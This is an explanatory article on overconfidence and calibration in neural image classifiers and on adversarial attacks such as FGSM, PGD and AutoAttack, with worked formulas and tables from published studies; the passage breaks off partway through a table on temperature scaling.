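# Overconfidence in Neural Classifiers, and Whether Training on Noisy or Rescaled Data Makes Them Harder to Attack

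## Confidence, calibration and adversarial attacks

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sound recordings, into a fixed list of classes. Training adjusts its parameters, a large set of numbers, until its output agrees with the correct labels on a collection of examples. Along with each class, the classifier outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, which users tend to read as the chance that the class is right, but which is often too high. An attacker can also make the classifier mislabel an image, frequently with a confidence close to 1, by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Some researchers suspect that overconfidence and vulnerability to these attacks are related, and some have tried to reduce both with changes to the training data that require little extra computation, such as adding random noise or randomly rescaling the data.

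### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, its logit. A logit can be any real number and has no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_k$. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses that value as the network's confidence, and most later work does the same.

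A network that classifies animal photographs might give one picture the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox. Softmax exponentiates these to get 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, then divides each by their sum, about 11.21, to give 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The network therefore predicts cat with confidence 0.66. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.86, and multiplying the original logits by five raises it to 0.99. The prediction is still cat because it depends only on which logit is largest, but the confidence rises because it depends on how much larger that logit is than the others. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee that predictions made with confidence 0.99 are right 99 times in a hundred.

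### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. In a perfectly calibrated classifier, out of all the predictions with confidence 0.8, exactly 80% are correct, and the same holds at every other level. A finite test set rarely contains many predictions with precisely the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, averaged with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

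$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. The following example shows the sum for 100 predictions in three bins.

| Predictions in bin | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
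| 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.040 |

The ECE is 0.080, or 8%. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so this classifier is overconfident. The ECE alone doesn't show this, because its formula takes absolute values and an underconfident classifier with gaps of the same size would get the same score.

ECE has two further limits. First, its value depends on the binning. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions and cautioned that ECE estimates can be strongly biased. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little. Second, a low ECE does not guarantee that confidence helps identify errors. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9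 is well calibrated, but its confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) found almost exactly this in a model that answers questions about images. The confidence the model stated in words had an ECE of only 0.011, yet a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one just 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A signal taken from inside the same model had a worse ECE, 0.053, but ranked the correct answer higher 95% of the time.

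### Three things called overconfidence

The word covers three different failures, which researchers measure on different inputs.

One form of overconfidence is confidence above accuracy on ordinary test inputs, which resemble the training data. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% for a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. They reduced it to 1.26% with temperature scaling, which divides all the network's logits by a single number, the temperature, fitted on data held back from training. Minderer and colleagues later found several newer designs well calibrated without any correction, and Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that more recent ones are underconfident. One of their models, ConvNeXt, had an ECE of 9.4% on the large photograph collection ImageNet because its confidence was too low, and temperature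 scaling cut this to 1.6%. Overconfidence on ordinary inputs seems to be specific to certain architectures and training recipes, and it is easy to correct.

A classifier can also be confident about inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Its mean confidence was 0.800, even though none of the ten classes could be correct.

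Classifiers can also be confidently wrong about inputs that an attacker has altered. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixels of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. Their network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Hein and colleagues measured three networks and found that these failures do not always occur together. For noise images, they used smoothed random pixels and training images with the pixels shuffled.

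| Network | Test accuracy | Mean confidence on test images | On noise images | On attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.49% | 0.991 | 0.463 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 91.13% | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, noise images added to training | 91.13% | 0.946 | 0.100 | 1.000 |

The MNIST network is not overconfident on test images on average, since its mean confidence is slightly below its accuracy, but it is almost certain on attacked images. Hein and colleagues trained the network in the bottom row with added noise images, rewarding it for giving all ten classes equal probability on them. Its confidence on noise fell to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes, but it remained about 3.5 points overconfident on test images and fully confident on attacked ones. These figures are mean confidences, a cruder measure than ECE, and the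 last column does not show how many attacks succeeded.

Calibrating a network with temperature scaling does not protect it from adversarial images. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, which never changes which logit is largest, so the network assigns every input the same class as before. Any altered image that fooled the original network therefore fools the calibrated one too. An attack also doesn't need to produce high confidence to succeed, since a network with three classes can predict the wrong one with a probability of only 0.34.

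Researchers have mostly treated the three problems separately. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* that methods for estimating confidence on ordinary inputs often fail on unfamiliar or attacked ones.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's limits

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces the best-known illustration, which Goodfellow and colleagues published. A network labels a photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change of 0.007 per pixel, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the network labels the photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

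"Slightly" needs a definition, and the usual one is a norm, a measure of the size of the change. If $\delta_i$ is the change to input value $i$, the two norms in widest use are

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with black at 0 and white at 1, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 on both. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 therefore permits the overall shift and forbids the white pixel, while an L2 limit of 1 does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner (2016) state in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such distance perfectly measures what people see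 as similar.

The limit on the size of the perturbation is written ε (epsilon). The norm and ε together determine which altered inputs are permitted, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call this set the threat model. The usual L-infinity limits are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255, about 0.03, for CIFAR-10. Robustness figures can't be compared unless their norm and ε are given.

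Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and its gradient, which measures how much the output would change with a small change in each input value. A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another, which works surprisingly often. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a second MNIST network partly on adversarial examples, and images built against it still caused 40.9% errors on the original. Images built against the original caused 19.6% errors on the second network, slightly more than the 17.9% from their white-box attack on it. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without, so the white-box attack evidently didn't cause all the errors it could have. One possible reason is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients are a poor guide to finding them.

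An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. The importance of such attacks became clear with defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one. This defence had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner worked out why those attacks failed, wrote new ones, and fooled the defended networks on every image.

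### The named attacks

Five attacks recur in the literature on noise and rescaling. Three of them work within a fixed ε. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the training loss $J$ once and moves every input value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x, y)\bigr)$$

where $y$ is the correct class. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and, whenever a step leaves the permitted set, moves the input back to the nearest point inside it. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, runs four attacks on each input and counts a success if any of them works. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest sufficient change, and one searches at random without using gradients at all.

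The other two attacks look for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proposed its attack as a way to measure robustness. The attack treats the classifier as linear around the current input, steps to the nearest decision boundary of this linear approximation, and repeats until the real classifier's answer changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty that stays positive until the logit of the attacker's chosen class exceeds all the others. It then searches for the penalty weight that gives the smallest successful change.

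At a fixed ε, FGSM is the weakest attack, PGD is stronger and AutoAttack is the strongest. Among attacks that seek small changes, DeepFool finds smaller ones than FGSM at similar rates of success, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Carlini and Wagner reported that their attack produced less distortion than any earlier method they compared, though it takes much more computing time. These two rankings are hard to combine because the first compares success at a fixed perturbation size, while the second compares the size of the perturbations. *AttackBench* (2024) tries to put gradient-based attacks on a common scale by scoring them across all perturbation sizes. Its follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), describes the score as closeness to the smallest possible change within a fixed number of passes through the model.

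The choice of attack can determine how robust a model appears. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and found less robustness than the original papers had reported in all but one. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. One CIFAR-10 model classified 89.48% of test images correctly under one version of PGD but 0% under another version with a different loss function.

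### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack. Computing the true worst case is intractable in general, as *RobustBlack* (2024) explains, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound that a better attack can lower. Ordinary networks often have robust accuracy close to zero. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a network trained only on clean data classified 0 of 10,000 attacked inputs correctly at ε = 0.1.

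Attack success rate is less settled, because papers divide by different things. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, and asks what share of them the attack turned into errors. On that definition,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

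*Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) instead divides the number of inputs misclassified after the attack by the number of unaltered inputs. Read literally, this includes inputs the model misclassified before the attack. A third possibility is to count only new errors but divide by all inputs.

The difference matters whenever a defence lowers clean accuracy. For example, two models might be tested on the same 1,000 images. Model A classifies 900 correctly before the attack and model B classifies 600, and the attack overturns exactly half of each model's correct answers.

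| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy | 45% | 30% |
| New errors as a share of initially correct images | 50% | 50% |
| New errors as a share of all images | 45% | 30% |
| All errors after the attack as a share of all images | 55% | 70% |

Model B is as easy to attack as model A, harder or easier, depending on the row. The ranking of published models can also depend on the measure. In Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10, a model from Madry and colleagues has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, and one from Ding and colleagues has 84.36% and 41.44%. The attack causes new errors on 42.9% of all images for the Ding model and 43.1% for the Madry model, which makes the Ding model slightly harder to attack. If only the images each model first classified correctly are counted, the figures are 50.9% and 49.5%, which makes the Ding model easier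 to attack.

Defended models usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared 186 networks trained on adversarial examples with ordinary networks for the same tasks, and all 186 had lower clean accuracy. Even the ten most robust in each category trailed the best ordinary network by 6 to 21 percentage points. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting clean accuracy for any proposed defence, because a defence that ruins performance on normal inputs may be of no use where attacks are rare.

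The attack success rate can still mislead when it is calculated over only the initially correct images, which is the most common advice. Suppose a defence applied to model A does nothing except make it misclassify, before any attack, 300 of the 450 images that the attack would have overturned. The model now classifies 600 images correctly before the attack and loses 150 of them, so the attack success rate drops from 50% to 25%. Robust accuracy is still 45% because the defence has not protected any images from the attack, which is clear only when clean and robust accuracy are reported together.

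## Why ordinary training puts no check on confidence

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, write that nothing stops a model from deciding confidently in "uncertain regions", the parts of the input space that the training data do not represent. They were criticising adversarial training, which adds deliberately perturbed copies of the training examples to the data. In their view, each copy usually strengthens the network in a single direction around the original example, and the network stays easy to fool in the others. They used the claim about uncertain regions to motivate their own defence and did not test it separately. Ordinary training lacks even the perturbed copies, so the claim should apply to it at least as strongly. Whether the claim is right depends on the softmax function, the training loss, the choice of training inputs and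 the network's architecture.

### Softmax cannot answer "none of these"

Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so a network whose only classes are animals and vehicles must divide all its probability among them, even when the photograph shows a house number. Its least confident output is an equal probability for each class, which is also what it would output for a blurred image that could belong to any of them.

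Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same number $c$ to every logit changes nothing, because the factor $e^c$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^c\,e^{z_k}}{e^c\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

The logits (2, 0), (102, 100) and (−98, −100) all give a confidence of 0.881. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not tie the overall level of the logits to how familiar the input is. Training therefore gives no reason to read the last pair as strong evidence against both classes.

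*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that softmax output need not match the true class probabilities. Even if it did, a classifier could still be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose pictures of cats and dogs are equally common, and a certain pattern of static appears in one in a billion cat pictures and one in a hundred billion dog pictures. If a picture with this pattern must show a cat or a dog, the probability that it shows a cat is 100/101, or about 0.99. A classifier that estimated this probability perfectly would therefore report 0.99 for an image that almost never occurs.

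*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) explains that an ordinary classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class given the input, but not $p(x)$, the probability of encountering that input at all. A system that also estimated $p(x)$ could lower its confidence when an input was improbable.

### The loss keeps falling as the logits grow

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. With two classes it depends only on the lead $m$ of the correct logit over the other:

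$$L = -\log p_y = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

The table shows the loss for three pairs of logits, with the correct class first. The last column is $1 - p_y$, the rate at which the loss falls as the correct logit rises.

| Logits | Confidence | Loss | Rate of fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| (4, 0) | 0.982 | 0.0181 | 0.0180 |
| (10, 0) | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

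The prediction is correct in every row, so counting errors would not distinguish the rows. But the loss falls by a factor of seven from the first row to the second, and by a factor of 400 from the second to the third. It falls more slowly as the gap between the logits grows, though it never stops falling, so no finite pair of logits minimises it. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) states that if the classifier can separate the training set without error, the size of the predictor must grow towards infinity to drive the loss towards zero.

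A network can enlarge its logits without learning anything new about the classes. If a three-layer network has no offset terms and uses the common ReLU units described below, doubling all its weights multiplies every logit by eight and leaves every prediction unchanged. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on tasks such as addition modulo 113, without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. They found that once the networks got every training example right, the updates pointed largely in a direction that scaled up the logits without changing the predictions.

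In those experiments the growth stopped only when the arithmetic failed. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a very small number to 1 gives exactly 1, so when the correct logit leads by enough, the computed probability is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. For two classes, this takes a lead of about 17. Prieto and colleagues also built an optimiser that removes the scaling part of each update, and their networks then began to do well on unseen examples without the long delay typical of these tasks. This is good evidence that much of the training had gone into scaling. However, the tasks were small and artificial, and most image classifiers train with some weight decay, which counteracts weight growth.

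Cross-entropy does penalise overconfidence where labels conflict. If the logits are (10, 0) and the second class is the correct one, the loss is 10. Suppose the same input appears many times and carries the first label in nine cases out of ten. The average loss is then

$$-0.9\log p - 0.1\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first class. It is lowest at $p = 0.9$, where it equals 0.325, and at $p = 0.99995$ it has risen to 1.0. Minderer and colleagues note that cross-entropy therefore guarantees perfect calibration at its minimum if the data are infinite. In a real training set each photograph usually appears once, with one label, and a large network can fit all the labels. No conflict is left to penalise high confidence, and larger logits lower the loss on every example.

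Guo and colleagues saw the effect on test images. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 and cut the learning rate, the size of each update, after 250 passes through the data. After that, the test error fell from 29% to 27%, but the cross-entropy loss on the test images rose because the network's probabilities got worse. In other experiments, adding layers or making them wider raised the calibration error. Stronger weight decay lowered it, even beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. These results fit the account of growing logits, although Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. Size is probably not the whole explanation either, since *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an analysis by Bai and colleagues showing that overconfidence does not come solely from having too many parameters.

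### Calibration measurements from 2017 to 2026

Overconfidence depends on more than growing logits, which alone should make newer and larger networks the most overconfident. Measurements from 2017 suggested that pattern. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues found an ECE of 4.85% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, and 16.53% for their 110-layer network. Minderer and colleagues later compared 180 models from 16 families and found that the trend had largely ended. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use the convolutions of earlier image networks, were both accurate and well calibrated. Within most families, larger models still had slightly higher calibration error, but the differences between families were more important.

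Later results are mixed. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 ImageNet models and found that more accurate models tend to have lower calibration error, the opposite of the 2017 pattern. Hekler and colleagues examined six models and found that calibration error rose with accuracy in the newest ones, which were underconfident. *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (2026) reports an ECE of 12.80% for ResNet-152, more than double what Guo and colleagues measured for a network of the same name.

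| Source | Network | ECE on ImageNet | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2017 | DenseNet-161 | 6.28% | Overconfident |
| Guo and colleagues, 2017 | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | Overconfident |
| Hekler and colleagues, 2025 | Vision Transformer | 3.8% | Overconfident |
| Hekler and colleagues, 2025 | ConvNeXt | 9.4% | Underconfident |
| *Order-Preserving Calibration*, 2026 | ResNet-152 | 12.80% | Not given |

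The two ResNet-152 figures suggest that calibration depends heavily on the training recipe, not just the architecture. The newer figure may reflect either overconfidence or underconfidence. *V-ECE* (2026) offers a way to distinguish them in the two-class case by splitting the calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts that add up to the total.

Newer models can be underconfident even though the standard loss favours ever larger logits. One likely reason is that many recent training recipes change the loss. Label smoothing, for example, replaces the target probability of 1 with something like 0.9, which has the same effect as the conflicting labels above. With two classes, the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit leads by about 2.2, and it rises beyond that. Hekler and colleagues did not isolate which part of the newer recipes makes their models underconfident.

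Studies also disagree on whether more training data improves calibration. Hesse and colleagues found that moving from ImageNet's usual 1,000-class version to a much larger one cut the calibration error of convolutional networks from 0.0048 to 0.0026, and that of transformers from 0.0046 to 0.0027. These figures combine two measures, so they are not comparable with the ECEs above. Minderer and colleagues had earlier increased the pretraining data of one model family up to 300-fold and found no consistent effect. They compared the models after temperature scaling, which removes simple over- or underconfidence, and that may account for some of the disagreement. Large amounts of data do not guarantee good calibration. In the study by Hesse and colleagues, models that match images to text, which typically learn from very large collections, had an average calibration error of 0.0337, against 0.0044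 for comparable standard models.

### Training examines the network only where there are data

All these measurements use test images that resemble the training images. For other inputs, ordinary training has no direct check at all, because the quantity it minimises is an average over the $N$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Two networks that give the same outputs on these $N$ inputs have the same loss, even if their outputs differ on other inputs. The training set leaves out almost all possible inputs. A grid of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, allows about $10^{236}$ different images, and the MNIST training set has 60,000.

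Suppose the top-left pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. The weights that connect this pixel to the network are always multiplied by zero during training, so they never affect the loss, and without weight decay they keep their random initial values. If a new image has a white top-left pixel, these weights shift the logits by an amount that training did not constrain.

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) give a general proof, for squared-error loss, that a network can have many parameter settings that fit the training data as well as possible but can produce arbitrarily large outputs on other inputs. Because these settings all have the same training loss, a trained network's outputs away from its data depend on its architecture, its starting weights and the path that training takes.

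### ReLU networks far from the data

For one large class of architectures, Hein and colleagues proved that confidence becomes extreme far from the data. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

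$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

The vectors $v_k$ and the constants $a_k$ differ from region to region. The theorem assumes that no region has two classes with the same vector $v_k$. For almost every input $x$, multiplying $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$ then drives the confidence to one:

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\,\max_k\, p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

"Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume. The result applies to fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, average and max pooling, and a variant called leaky ReLU. It does not establish whether the confident prediction is right.

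The proof follows a ray outwards from the origin. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that has left a region can never return to it. There are finitely many regions, and the ray must therefore enter a last one and stay there. In that region, the logit of class $k$ at the point $\alpha x$ is $\alpha(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over any other class $j$ is

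$$\alpha\,(v_{k^*} - v_j)\cdot x + (a_{k^*} - a_j)$$

The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the second is fixed, so every lead grows without limit and the softmax probability of the leading class tends to one. The argument can fail when classes tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$, but if all the vectors $v_k$ differ, such ties occur only on a set of zero volume.

One example is a network that takes a single number $x$ as input. It has two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x-2)$, and its logits are $z_A = h_1$ and $z_B = 3h_2$. Suppose all the training inputs lie between 1 and 4, with class A below 3 and class B above.

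| Input $x$ | Hidden units | Logits (A, B) | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | A | 0.731 |
| 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | A | 0.881 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 4, 6 | B | 0.881 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 9 | B | 0.982 |
| 8 | 8, 6 | 8, 18 | B | 0.99995 |
| −8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Tie | 0.5 |

The network is only moderately confident on the training range. For $x$ above 3, class B's logit exceeds class A's by $2x - 6$. This gap keeps growing beyond the data, and at $x = 8$, twice the largest training input, the network's confidence in B is nearly 1. For $x$ below zero, both units are off and both logits stay at zero. The theorem's condition excludes this case because the two classes share the same vector there. Hein and colleagues consider such a case hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway.

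Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only moves the point of near-certainty further out. The problem is caused by the logits' linear growth, which Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network avoids. In this design, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump approaches zero, the logits become equal, and the confidence approaches $1/K$ for $K$ classes. Both designs use the softmax function and cross-entropy loss, so neither softmax nor the loss is enough by itself to produce near-certainty far from the data.

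The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. To see whether the effect occurs among valid images, Hein and colleagues searched for the smallest factor by which they could multiply an image of random noise to raise a network's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. After they brought the pixel values back into the permitted range, each network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. If the noise is evenly spread over the permitted range, a factor of 8.1 pushes about seven-eighths of the values to the maximum or beyond, so many of these images would be nearly blank.

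The theorem does not cover layer normalisation, which many current networks use. This component rescales a network's internal signals to a standard mean and spread for each input, which breaks the linear growth. Ziomek and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence on squared error, one such layer keeps the expected output bounded however far the input lies from the data. Without such a layer, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. In their small experiments, ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while the outputs of networks with a single normalisation layer levelled off.

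A bounded output still allows near-certainty, since a logit lead of 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995. The bound also comes from squared error, which sets a finite target for every example, whereas cross-entropy does not. With layer normalisation, confidence is no longer guaranteed to tend to one, but it will not necessarily fall.

### Confidence on unfamiliar images

On unfamiliar images more ordinary than scaled-up noise, confidence tends to drop, though often not by much. Hein and colleagues tested each of their networks on images from other datasets, and the table gives the lowest and highest mean confidence among those datasets. For the last column, they started from noise images and adjusted each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible.

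| Training data | Classes | Own test images | Other datasets | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.991 | 0.492 to 0.821 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 10 | 0.980 | 0.722 to 0.732 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.949 | 0.738 to 0.800 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.751 | 0.531 to 0.592 | 1.000 |

All four networks were trained with weight decay, so weight decay alone does not prevent overconfidence. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 0.738 on photographs of classrooms, which belong to none of its ten classes. An even split among those classes would give a confidence of 0.1.

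Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the drop is a general pattern. They compared predictions on eight datasets with the best guess a network could make without using the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training labels. Predictions moved closer to that guess as the test inputs became easier for a separate small model to distinguish from the training inputs. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs matched the learned weights poorly, so the signal shrank as it passed through the layers. The output then depended mostly on the fixed offsets, which roughly encoded the average label.

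This finding is compatible with the ReLU theorem. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues mostly tested inputs that differ from the training data in kind, such as sketches or rotated digits, and limited the size of inputs in their mathematical analysis. The tendency they found has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and they say they do not yet know when one can rely on it. Even if the output drifted completely to the average label, the classifier would still assign some class, because the training labels include no option to abstain.

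Milder changes to the data often have the opposite effect. On ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of photographs collected by the original procedure, Hekler and colleagues found that ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points for older architectures and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for newer, underconfident ones. The cause in both groups appears to be that confidence rose relative to accuracy, which worsened the older models' overconfidence and offset the newer models' underconfidence. A lower ECE on unfamiliar data can therefore come from two errors that partly cancel.

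### Images built to earn high confidence

Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would cause a network to make a confident mistake. They tested AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and a LeNet trained on MNIST, using an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm kept the best image found so far for each class, randomly changed one of them, and replaced a class's best image whenever the new image received higher confidence for that class. One version changed pixels independently and produced images resembling television static. Another evolved small formulas that turn a pixel's position into a colour, which produced regular patterns.

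Both versions easily fooled the MNIST network, whose median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 rounds of evolution for images in which people could see no digit. The ImageNet network was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although confidence reached at least 99% for 45 classes. For regular patterns, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these patterns contained a few features typical of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball, without the overall shape of the object.

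Some of the images fooled more than one network. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet. Averaging the confidence of three architectures did not prevent the attack, since evolution still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 classes. The algorithm searched for these images, so the figures show that confident errors exist and are easy to find, but they do not measure how often a network would make such errors on images encountered by chance.

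Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation that a classifier does not model $p(x)$ and that training examines only a small share of possible inputs. The classifier draws boundaries between classes, and the region it assigns to a class may be far larger than the part its training examples occupy. An image in that region, far from every boundary, can receive high confidence without resembling any training example.

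An obvious response is to add an extra class for images that fit none of the existing ones. Nguyen and colleagues labelled their images "fooling images", retrained the MNIST network with this eleventh class, and evolved new images to fool the retrained network. After 15 rounds, the extra class made up a quarter of the training data, but evolution still produced unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 such images cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had partly learned to detect the kind of formula that generated the images. People had used the same kind of formula to make 70 pictures of recognisable objects, and the network put 45 of them in the fooling class.

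## Ways of building doubt into a classifier

Adding a class for nonsense images did not stop new nonsense images from fooling the MNIST network. Researchers have also tried to make classifiers less certain by rescaling the logits after training, training networks to give low confidence on noise, averaging over many possible weights, changing the network's units, and letting the classifier abstain. Most of this work concerns confidence on ordinary or unfamiliar images. It has been tested less against attacks, and those tests are often weak.

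### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which corrects confidence on ordinary inputs, divides every logit by the same temperature $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Guo and colleagues choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out data. A network that fits its training set perfectly still makes errors on these data, so excess confidence raises the loss. Suppose a two-class network always gives its preferred class a lead of 10, for a confidence of 0.99995, but is right on only 90% of the held-out examples. As with conflicting labels, the loss is then lowest at a confidence of 0.9, which requires a temperature of about 4.6.

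More flexible corrections did no better on the 110-layer CIFAR-100 network. Its ECE was 1.26% with a single temperature and 1.32% with a separate adjustment for each class. A full matrix of adjustments overfitted the held-out data and raised the ECE to 25.49%, worse than with no correction. The per-class multipliers were nearly equal, which suggests that the error lay mostly in the overall scale of the logits, as expected from the account of growing logits.

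The table shows the effect of a temperature of 5 on three inputs. The first class is correct for the ordinary and attacked images, and neither class is correct for the third.

| Input | Logits | Confidence | Logits at $T=5$ | Confidence at $T=5$ | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | (10, 0) | 0.99995 | (2, 0) | 0.881 | First |
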